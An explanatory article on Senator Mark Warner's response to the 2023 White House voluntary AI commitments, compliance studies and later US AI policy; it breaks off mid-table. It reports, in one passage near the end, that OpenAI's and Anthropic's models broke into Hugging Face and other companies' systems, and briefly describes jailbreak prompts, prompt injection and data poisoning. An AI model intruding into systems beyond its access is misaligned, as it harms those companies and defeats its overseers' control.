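# Mark Warner's response to the July 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments

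## What the companies promised and what Warner said

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made eight voluntary commitments about how they would develop and release artificial intelligence. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded the same day. He called the commitments "a step in the right direction" but said that industry promises were not enough and that "some degree of regulation" was also necessary.

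According to the *Biography* on his office's website, Warner spent 20 years in technology and business before entering politics, co-founded the company that became the mobile carrier Nextel, and invested in hundreds of start-ups. He was governor of Virginia from 2002 to 2006 and won his Senate seat in 2008. He became the Intelligence Committee's vice chairman when Republicans took the Senate in January 2025, and he still holds that post in December 2026, though probably not for long. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) says Democrats will take control of Congress on 3 January 2027, and *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actor are…* (Walsh, 2026) calls him the committee's incoming chairman.

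### The eight commitments

The White House published the text as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* and sorted the promises under safety, security and trust.

Under safety, the companies promised to red-team every major public release of a new model within the document's scope, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail or cause harm. They would use independent experts as well as their own staff. Testers would check whether a model could help someone acquire a biological, chemical or radiological weapon, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or copy itself. They would also examine what it could do with the tools and physical systems connected to it, and whether it discriminated. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that the companies did not settle on a common set of tests. They also did not explain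 what would follow from a bad result. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, notes that nothing in the text ties a red team's findings to the decision to release a model.

The companies' other safety promise was to share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum they would join or set up. Ee and O'Brien report that four of the seven launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days later. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the founders.

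The security promises begin with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023), a line-by-line commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes them as a software file holding billions to trillions of numbers. Anyone with the file can run the model, alter it or strip out its safeguards. The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked online in March 2023, CyberScoop reported. The companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, give access only to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a secure environment.

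This promise was easy to make. Training a frontier model (one at least as capable as any before it) took tens of millions of dollars, so the companies already had strong commercial reasons to guard the weights. The promise also applies only to unreleased weights. The full text doesn't cover a company's decision to publish its weights for anyone to download. The White House fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), has only a general line about releasing weights when the company intends to and has considered the security risks.

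The companies also agreed to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their systems, either through new prizes and contests or by extending the "bug bounty" schemes that software firms already run.

The most technical promise under trust concerned AI-generated media. The companies would develop watermarking, which embeds a signal in a file to show that an AI system made it, or provenance data, which attaches a record of the file's origin, or both. The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model but need not identify the user, and the companies would supply tools for checking whether content came from their systems. The fact sheet refers broadly to users knowing "when content is AI generated", but the full text covers only audio and visual content. Caleb Withers, a contributor to Scharre and colleagues, called the omission of text a missed opportunity, since the most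 powerful systems of the day mostly produced text. He also warned that deliberate editing can generally defeat a watermark.

The companies also promised to publish a report with each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results. According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards*, firms had to disclose risks such as bias or inappropriate use but not eliminate them, and no outside group had to approve a release.

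The remaining two promises are much looser, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking either. The companies said they would prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy, and develop AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

### Scope, expiry and enforcement

Most of the concrete promises applied to models that did not yet exist. Where a commitment mentions particular models, the scope clause limits it to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House defined these as models more powerful than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The promises on red-teaming, weights, bug bounties, watermarking and public reports all have this limit, so none covered any product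 then on sale. Tim Fist, also writing in Scharre and colleagues, added that these promises would also exclude a new model only as capable as GPT-4 and, it seemed, narrow systems without GPT-4's breadth.

The word "current" makes the clause ambiguous. If it meant July 2023, the promises would cover every later model that beat GPT-4. If it meant the day of each new release, a company could keep releasing models slightly weaker than the leader without ever having to red-team them. The White House changed the comparison in September 2023, when eight more companies signed. From then on, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records, a new model was compared with the most advanced model that the signatory itself had produced. For a company some way behind the leaders, this meant that more of its future models were covered.

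The companies also intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", wording that the White House kept in the September version, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The commitments have no fixed end date, and nobody has the job of deciding when a law is similar enough. By agreeing to this wording, the companies accepted that regulation might one day replace their promises.

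Until then they faced no monitoring and no penalty under the commitments. In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported for the Associated Press that some of the promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said the administration would use "every lever that we have in the federal government", but NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2023), found no exact outline of how. However, the law firm Kelley Drye argued four days later, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, could enforce the commitments. Its power to do so would come from existing law rather than from the commitments themselves.

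### Warner's statement

Warner's office published his six-sentence response as *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action* (2023). He opens by saying that he is glad to see the administration taking steps on the security and trust of AI systems, then adds that "this is just the beginning". He thanks the White House but not the companies.

Warner then wrote that businesses were building AI into wider computer networks, in areas as different as consumer finance and critical infrastructure, and that the systems had to be safe there, "including through consumer-facing commitments and rules". He did not explain "consumer-facing" until three days later, in a letter to Biden that his office released as *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023). He meant promises to prevent specific abuses of people, as opposed to promises about how engineers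 develop a model. Under the scope clause, the model-specific promises did not cover the AI that banks and utilities were installing in July 2023, though Warner did not point this out in his first response.

Warner criticized the industry in one sentence. He wrote that vendors often talk about their commitment to safety, yet "we have repeatedly seen the expedited release" of products that are open to exploitation and misuse and that give unreliable answers. He gave no examples, but this is the closest he came to giving a reason to doubt voluntary promises.

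Warner concludes that the commitments are a step in the right direction, but that "we need more than industry commitments" and also need some degree of regulation. He ends by pledging to keep working to make vendors put security first, combat bias and release new technology responsibly.

Warner's statement was mild and short on detail. He named no bill, agency or penalty, and did not use the words "binding" or "accountability". He also did not mention deepfakes, the realistic AI-made images, audio and video of real people that he would later try to legislate on. "Some degree of regulation" could mean anything from a duty to publish test results to a ban on training large models without a licence. At least one signatory was more specific that day. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in a blog post that his company supported a "licensing regime for highly capable models", as O'Brien and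 Miller reported.

### The letters of April 2023

When Warner wrote "as I have said before", he was referring to letters he had sent to the chief executives of ten companies on 26 April 2023, twelve weeks before the White House announcement. Five of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) later made the July commitments. The other five were Apple, Midjourney, Percipient.ai, Scale AI and Stability AI. His office published the text in *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse* (2023). In it he wrote that, beyond industry commitments, "some level of regulation is necessary in this field", which is nearly the same as his sentence in July.

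The letters give much of the reasoning that is missing from the July statement. Warner argued that AI has security weaknesses distinct from ordinary software bugs. A developer may not know where its training data came from or whether the data are accurate. An attacker can tamper with the data so that the model learns something false or harmful (data poisoning), or craft an input that causes a trained model to make a mistake (an adversarial example). He wrote that these attacks do more damage as companies build models into larger systems without fully mapping how the parts depend on each other.

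Warner also said that over the previous six months researchers had repeatedly bypassed the rules of prominent public models with "clever (and often foreseeable) prompts", and had used widely adopted models to write malware and draft more sophisticated phishing messages. These examples are the evidence behind the July complaint about hasty releases. They support the charge that products were exploitable, and by calling the prompts "often foreseeable" Warner implied that the products' makers should have known. He did not name any products, even in these examples.

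Warner then asked sixteen questions, with answers due by 26 May. Some anticipated the July commitments. He asked whether third parties tested the company's systems, how it kept intruders away from its models, and whether it used the risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body. Other questions concerned products already in use and covered matters that the July text does not address. Warner asked whether customers received accurate documentation of the training data, how the company guarded against prompt injection (instructions slipped into a model's input to hijack its behaviour), how it would alert customers who had built the model into their own products if something went wrong, and how it had handled past security incidents. In the last question, he invited the companies to name any security problem unique to AI that policymakers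 should address.

### How far the White House agreed

Warner and the administration still agreed on the need for law. In the preface to the commitments, the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing the risks of AI would take new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement. Biden told the assembled executives much the same in his *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), calling the commitments "a promising step". Zients told Axios (2023) that the government needed legislation to hire experts and to gain "regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable". If anything, the White House's text of 21 July used stronger language about regulation than Warner's of the same day.

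Biden and Warner viewed the companies differently. Biden said the commitments were "real" and "concrete" and would help the industry meet its obligations to the public. Warner weighed them against the industry's record of releasing products too soon. As a senator, he would also help write any law, and in his 24 July letter to Biden he accepted that responsibility "ultimately lies with Congress". In the same letter, he asked the administration to extend the commitments to less capable models in the meantime. He then wrote to the companies on 16 August (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2023).

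## The gaps Warner named in the commitments

In a letter to Biden dated 24 July 2023, three days after the White House announcement, Warner set out what he thought the commitments lacked. He began by writing that they could "materially reduce" a range of security and safety risks. He then asked the administration to extend them to more models, add promises against specific abuses of people, and help companies report threats to the government. On 16 August he wrote to all seven signatories and to six companies that had not signed. In the accompanying press release, *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023), his office called the commitments "not fully comprehensive in scope or in participation".

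Warner presented all this as a stopgap until Congress passed laws on consumer and patient safety, national security, cyber-crime and secure development. Ee and O'Brien thought the commitments might become either a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. A longer list of promises could make a law look less urgent, a risk Warner did not discuss in any of the letters.

### Less capable and open-source models

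The original scope clause left out every model weaker than the best then available. Warner objected that such models "can produce the most frequent examples of misuse and compromise", partly because more people use them. He also wanted checks before release for the growing number of capable open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. He urged the signatories to extend all of the July promises to their weaker models, and complained that they did not "appear inclined" to do so. He made this complaint to Anthropic and Meta in almost the same words, although Meta published the weights of some of its most advanced models and most of the other signatories were more reluctant to do so.

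There is a good case for leaving weaker models out of the commitments. The most capable systems are the most likely to pose the gravest dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, so the few available testers should focus on them. Tim Fist, in Scharre and colleagues, noted that the seven signatories included most of the companies able to build a frontier model. He added that so many firms could build narrower systems that getting promises from all the relevant ones would be "near impossible".

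Fist makes a strong argument against pursuing every small developer, but Warner was mostly asking for something easier. He wanted companies that had already signed to cover their own weaker products. His request went too far in applying all of the commitments to those products. Paying outside experts to find out whether a small, dated model can help build a weapon would mostly waste their time. A short set of checks for common kinds of misuse would have suited his reasoning better.

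Open-source models raise a harder problem. Paul Scharre called the fact sheet's line on releasing weights "a gaping hole", and pointed out that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 model appeared online a day after Meta released it. Testing could have prevented this only if a bad result could stop the release, and the companies had not promised that.

Later research supports Warner on the scale of misuse, at least for deepfakes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined Civitai, a website where people share image models. It found 34,439 models their makers had tagged "Celebrity", almost all designed to produce realistic pictures of a named person, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. At least one of the targets had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer study of about 2,000 deepfake models built on Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular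 open model families, 96% targeted women. Most of the models on Civitai used LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. Someone could make an add-on with as few as 20 photographs, a consumer-grade computer and about 15 minutes.

This does not prove that weaker models cause the most misuse. Hawkins and colleagues counted downloads, and a single download could have led to no images or thousands. They also did not measure misuse of closed systems. They saw uploads jump in August 2024, when the newer and better Flux came out, so capability seems to have mattered as well as wide use.

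The White House's September 2023 scope clause, which compared each new model with the signatory's own best, did little to meet Warner's first request. It excluded products already on the market and any new model weaker than the company's flagship, including the kind of cheap, popular model that worried Warner. In its announcement, the White House attributed the September promises to the eight new signatories and did not say whether the first seven had accepted the new wording.

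The September text was also looser in places. Companies had to give attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This sensible qualification would have removed much of the waste in Warner's proposal if the White House had widened the scope to match.

### Abuses of people

Warner's second request was for a set of "lightweight consumer-facing commitments" against the most serious abuses. The signatories would promise to prevent:

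- non-consensual intimate imagery, to which he added child sexual abuse material in August;
- social scoring, which usually means rating people on their behaviour or character;
- real-time facial recognition where no existing legal protection or due-process safeguard applied;
- help with malicious cyber activity or with making biological or chemical agents.

He named three ways to do this: development practices, licensing terms that restrict what customers may do, and monitoring after release.

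The last item on the list overlaps with the July promise on red-teaming, but a promise to test for a danger is weaker than a promise to prevent it. The first three items do not appear in the July text, apart from general language about privacy and protecting children. Warner did not explain what made his proposals "lightweight". Monitoring how millions of customers use a product costs much more than adding a line to a licence, and it intrudes on their privacy.

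Model developers may also be the wrong people to ask. The 19th (2024), an American news outlet, reported that search engines can bury apps that make sexual deepfakes, payment processors can refuse to serve them, and their domain names can be withheld. Developers have less control, especially over open models. Once someone runs a model on their own computer, they can remove any filter, and the developer cannot see what they do. Site rules did not stop people from sharing models either. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake models on Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, whose policy forbids content published without the consent of the people shown. Enforcement can work when a site makes a serious effort. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material.

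The Biden administration turned to these other companies in May 2024. Two White House officials, Klein and Prabhakar (2024), called on payment firms, app stores, cloud providers and search engines to make voluntary commitments against image-based sexual abuse. The White House (2024) announced the results on 12 September. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source their training data responsibly, to stress-test their models against producing abusive images, and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". Common Crawl, which supplies web data for training, made only the sourcing promise. The payment services Cash App and Square said they would curb payments to companies that produce or publish abusive images. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, had already banned sharing tools designed to make them.

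These commitments met perhaps a quarter of Warner's second request. They covered one of the abuses on his list and left out social scoring, facial recognition and weapons. The developers promised better development practices but no licensing terms or monitoring after release. Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta, which had all signed the July 2023 commitments, did not join the promises on training data and testing, and neither did Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion. Google and Meta did describe measures on their search and social media services.

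The 2024 commitments were better in one respect than Warner might have expected, because they had no scope clause. A developer could not avoid them on the grounds that its model was weaker than the frontier. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* also judged them better targeted than the 2023 promises, because they gave companies different duties based on what they did. The White House attributed the 2024 commitments to its own May appeal and did not mention Warner.

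### Reporting threats to the government

Warner's third request came from private conversations with the companies. In the letter to Biden, he wrote that leading vendors had "confided that they would not know how best to report malicious activity", such as a suspected break-in to their own networks, or foreign actors using their tools to write malware or to mislead or intimidate voters. The July promise to share information did not solve this problem because it did not specify which agency companies should contact.

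Warner acknowledged that the government already had the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, an intelligence office that tracked foreign attempts to sway Americans. But he thought these bodies had "not been fully activated" to deal with AI companies. He therefore asked Biden to pursue the engagement strategy set out in the Senate's pending intelligence bill. That strategy would also have included business customers and independent researchers.

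Large technology companies presumably know how to contact the FBI. The companies may have meant that they did not know which agency wanted which information, but some may also have preferred to keep quiet. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) describes a case where knowing whom to call was probably not the main problem. A hacker, who was not thought to be linked to a foreign government, got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details of its technology. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but not the public, the FBI or other law enforcement. Warner's letter to the company that month asked how it had handled past security incidents. A clearer reporting channel helps companies that want to report incidents, but it does not address those that a company decides to keep to itself. One case cannot show how common that is.

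Little improved afterwards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* credited only two of the 16 signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, with sharing non-public information with the government by the end of 2024. They received credit for giving the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models, which is useful but not the same as reporting a break-in.

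In 2025 the Trump administration cut back some of the channels Warner had listed. It disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence in February and later moved to shrink the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which officials called "redundant", according to Newsday. The officials said other parts of the government would take over its core functions. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group, described the center as the last federal body dedicated to tracking state-sponsored interference in American institutions and elections. A company that found a foreign campaign aimed at voters would probably have had more trouble knowing whom to tell than when Warner wrote.

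### The companies that had not joined

The six companies outside the July agreement that received Warner's letters of 16 August 2023 were Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI. He told each of them that he had hoped to see it among the participants, and put five questions to it:

1. Was the company talking to the administration about joining?
2. Did it already do some or all of what the commitments described?
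3. If not, was it willing to commit to doing so?
4. Would it go further, above all by making promises against the abuses on Warner's list?
5. What other commitments did it think were essential?

Warner set no deadline, unlike in April. None of the six appears to have published a reply.

Adding signatories might add little if the priority was frontier AI, because the first seven companies already covered most of it. The commitments also suited some later signatories poorly. For example, companies that mostly do not develop models gain little from promising to protect model weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, agreed with Warner on widening participation and went further. In Nextgov's *Lawmaker pushes AI companies for more safety and security commitments*, he said that promises should reach "any entities building systems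 that impact people's lives" and should also cover civil rights and access to vital services.

The White House (2023) announced the second round on 12 September, less than a month after Warner's letters. The new signatories were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Two of them had been on his list. The White House announced that Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024. It is unclear whether Warner's letters influenced these decisions. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told Tech Brew (2024) that Apple's decision was "a natural outgrowth" of the AI products it had launched in June.

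Databricks, Midjourney and Mistral never joined, though Mistral signed a separate set of safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Half of the six companies Warner named eventually signed, so this gap narrowed more than the others. New companies that don't sign could widen it again. Black Forest Labs, which released Flux in August 2024, is not among the 16 signatories, and Hawkins and colleagues classed 29% of the Flux variants they examined as deepfake models.

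### One deepfake under each set of promises

A hypothetical case shows how much the different texts would have changed. In August 2023, someone downloads an open image model released the year before, retrains it on photographs of a colleague, and posts sexual pictures of her online. The model's developer has signed the commitments.

Under the July text, the developer owes her almost nothing. The scope clause excludes models already released, so the developer need not red-team this one, publish a report on it or offer a bounty for finding its flaws. The watermarking promise also covers only systems introduced after the company has developed its watermark. A watermark would not have prevented the pictures, though it could have helped the colleague prove that they were fake. The White House text did not require it to identify the user who made them. The general promise to advance privacy applies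 to the developer, but it is unclear what that promise requires here.

The September text gives the same result for this model, because it cannot be more powerful than the best model its developer has already produced. The two texts can differ on the developer's next release. If the new image model is more powerful than the old one but less powerful than DALL-E 2, the July benchmark for images, only the September promises apply. The developer must then test the model, report on it and mark its output, but neither text contains a promise to stop the model from making sexual images of real people.

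Warner's first request would have brought the old model under the existing promises, although a developer can no longer test a model before release once people have downloaded it. His second request is the only one aimed at the pictures. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a user's prompt, notice repeated attempts and close the account, but it can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The licence may forbid what the user did, but the developer will probably never find out. In 2024, five companies promised to remove nude images from their training data in some cases. This might make the next model worse at producing such pictures, but it would not change the copies already on people's computers.

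The person who made and posted the pictures had not signed any of these commitments. Only a law could bind him or a website that refused to take the pictures down.

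## Whether promises without legal force are enough

Warner never fully explained why industry commitments were not enough, but his complaint about "expedited release" suggests an argument. A company wins customers by releasing a model before its rivals do, and careful testing delays the release. If nobody checks whether the company did the testing it promised or penalizes it for failing to, it still gains as much by rushing as it did before the promise. Some companies will therefore release models too early unless a law prevents it.

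Harris (2024), a former Meta employee, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Facebook tried in 2018 to improve the time people spent on its platforms by showing fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok supplied the videos instead, and Facebook and Instagram later copied the format to win back market share. Harris called the White House commitments "positive steps" but thought they would fail for the same reason. A promise binds only the company that makes it, whereas a law on viral videos would also have applied to TikTok.

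A law may not be the only way to make companies keep their promises. A company that breaks a public promise can lose customers and staff, and Kelley Drye had argued that the Federal Trade Commission could act against it under existing law. Companies could also agree to let outside auditors inspect their work. But all of these depend on someone discovering the broken promise.

### Soft law and its critics

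Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation defended the White House's approach on the day of the announcement, in a statement published by ITIF, a technology think tank. They argued that governments can create and refine "soft law" (agreements and guidelines without legal force) much faster than statutes and regulations. Because AI was changing quickly, they wanted officials to work with industry experts and adjust the commitments as the risks changed. They also hoped that American allies would copy the approach and avoid "heavy-handed regulation" such as the EU's proposed AI Act. Warner saw the commitments as a step towards regulation, while Castro and Omaar saw them partly as a way to avoid it.

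The voluntary commitments moved much faster than Congress. Within two months, the White House rewrote the scope clause and added eight companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI. A statute written around GPT-4 might have become just as outdated. But the White House made little use of its freedom to revise the commitments. Fourteen months after Warner asked for promises against specific abuses, it had secured a separate agreement on only one of those abuses.

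The same day, Caitriona Fitzgerald, deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" and called for "meaningful, enforceable guardrails" to protect privacy and civil rights (EPIC, 2023). Her criticism was stronger than Warner's, since he had not mentioned enforcement. She directed her demand at federal regulators as well as Congress.

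Other senators mostly agreed with Warner. Axios reported that Richard Blumenthal called the commitments "a sound start" but "unspecific & voluntary", and insufficient without new laws. Ed Markey wanted Congress to act "before it's too late", and Amy Klobuchar also said Congress needed to act. Angus King welcomed the watermarking promise but wanted more. All four caucused with the Democrats, so their agreement did not show that a bill could pass a divided Congress.

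Klobuchar had fought for the Honest Ads Act, a bill on online political advertising, before social media platforms introduced their own transparency measures. Axios described this as a pattern in which lawmakers propose a bill, companies offer a new promise, and the bill fails. If the promises help defeat the bills, soft law has a drawback that Castro and Omaar left out. But Axios also blamed party disputes, uninterested leaders and intense lobbying, and any of these could have stopped the bills even if companies had promised nothing.

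### How the signatories scored

A year after the announcement, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done. All but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reporting. Her survey relied heavily on brief answers from the companies. At about the same time, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy".

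In August 2025, Jennifer Wang and three co-authors released a much more detailed assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the White House's own wording to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, including three for the promise on model weights, and scored each of the 16 signatories on all 30.

The researchers used only information that the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two researchers scored all 480 items independently and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, which also leaves a company plenty of room to decide for itself that it has complied.

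Meta said that it had kept its promise to share information because it published material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues credited Meta for public reporting but not for information sharing, because they counted only information shared beyond what was public.

On average, the companies met 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven signatories of July 2023 averaged 69.0% and the eight that joined that September 44.6%. The average also varied widely from one commitment to another:

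| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% or 17% |

The watermarking score overstates how well the companies kept this promise. Half of the 16 made no models that produce audio or images, so they could not break it, and the researchers generally gave them full marks. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%, still the best result for any commitment, though Apple, one of the eight, scored zero.

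The paper gives two average scores for model weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body, and the discrepancy remains in the version published in the conference proceedings in October 2025. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies that scored zero but the results table shows at 100%. Counting Palantir as zero produces the lower figure. Weight security has the lowest average either way.

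That result is also the least useful for judging Warner's claim. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. A company with excellent security might publish nothing about it, because the details could help a thief, and so score zero.

The low scores on public reporting are harder to excuse because the companies had specifically promised disclosure. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) received credit for reporting safety evaluations. The White House text also required companies to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in the same reports, which Wang and colleagues overlooked when they wrote that only the reporting commitment required disclosure. The average score for red-teaming was 35%, and only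 OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk on the list. Some of the others barely develop models, but Microsoft did not have that excuse, and it received no credit for reporting safety evaluations. This is the study's best evidence for Warner's view.

High scores are also hard to interpret because nobody knows what the signatories would have done without the commitments. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies were already red-teaming their models before release, so a company could earn points for red-teaming without changing anything. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which by then included Amazon and Meta, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, or companies that already did more safety work may have been more likely to join.

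Wang and colleagues suggested that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they had done for each commitment and what had changed. They acknowledged that there was little evidence comparing voluntary rules with mandatory ones. Their scores show that the promises left the public unable to tell whether many companies had complied, but not that a law would have produced better conduct.

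### From Biden's order to Trump's framework

Three months after the announcement, Biden added some legal force with an executive order. Signed on 30 October 2023, it required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. Donald Trump rescinded it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The voluntary commitments remained in place, at least on paper, because nobody formally withdrew them. The order's legal force did not make it durable, which is a reason to prefer a statute.

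Trump's order of 2 June 2026 returned to voluntary cooperation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities within 60 days. The National Security Agency would use the test to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could ask whether a model qualified and, if it did, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The order ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval process.

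An earlier draft of the order had set the review window at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow product releases. Their objection supports the first part of Warner's argument, that companies highly value quick releases, even when the review is optional.

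The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said the framework could fall short if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Outsiders could not judge the last two because the administration kept the details secret. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished the next day.

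The 2023 commitments were at least public, so Wang and colleagues could score them. Nobody outside the process could do the same for a secret framework. Keeping the list of what companies have agreed to do secret is much harder to justify than keeping the tests secret, which makes sense because a published test of hacking ability could help hackers and let developers train their models to pass.

Some companies did cooperate in 2026. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave it early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. But in June the government had used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively off the market until the company improved their security. After that, other developers had good reason to cooperate even without a formal duty. Voluntary review may work better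 when the government can compel companies to comply, although OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give federal testers access before the government used these controls.

### Calls for binding standards

Serious failures in the summer of 2026 strengthened the critics' case. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later said its own models had broken into other companies' systems three times. On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders asking for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government. The signers included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and a federal law that would leave states free to go further.

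The letter acknowledged that recent voluntary agreements had made AI development more transparent, but argued that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". Its demands went well beyond Warner's July 2023 statement. The hacking incidents are good evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate, but weaker evidence for the proposed remedy, because the letter does not explain what the standards should require or how an audit would have caught the problem.

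The White House responded to the wider alarm with more promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reports that it called for independent audits, internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and an independent board-level committee to review each company's progress. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the commitment "a start". Trump called it "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

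The audits improve on the 2023 commitments. According to Duball's summary of a New York Times report published on the day of the signing, the newspaper had seen emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Staff had raised concerns about the models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack, and the company had ignored them. An independent auditor might catch a lapse like that, but the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores the auditor.

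## The laws Warner proposed on AI security and deepfakes

Warner's AI bills became much stricter between 2023 and 2026. The early ones assigned tasks to federal agencies and made participation voluntary for companies. By September 2026 he wanted a federal board that could set enforceable standards for companies. None of his four main AI security bills has become law, although Congress enacted one part of the 2024 bill in separate legislation.

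| Bill | Introduced | Main duty | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI Risk Management Act | November 2023, led by Jerry Moran (R) | Federal agencies follow the NIST risk framework | No fines for AI companies | Died with that Congress in January 2025 |
| Secure AI Act | 1 May 2024, with Thom Tillis (R) | Federal agencies track AI flaws and incidents; companies report if they wish | No fines for AI companies | Died in January 2025, but its NSA centre became law separately |
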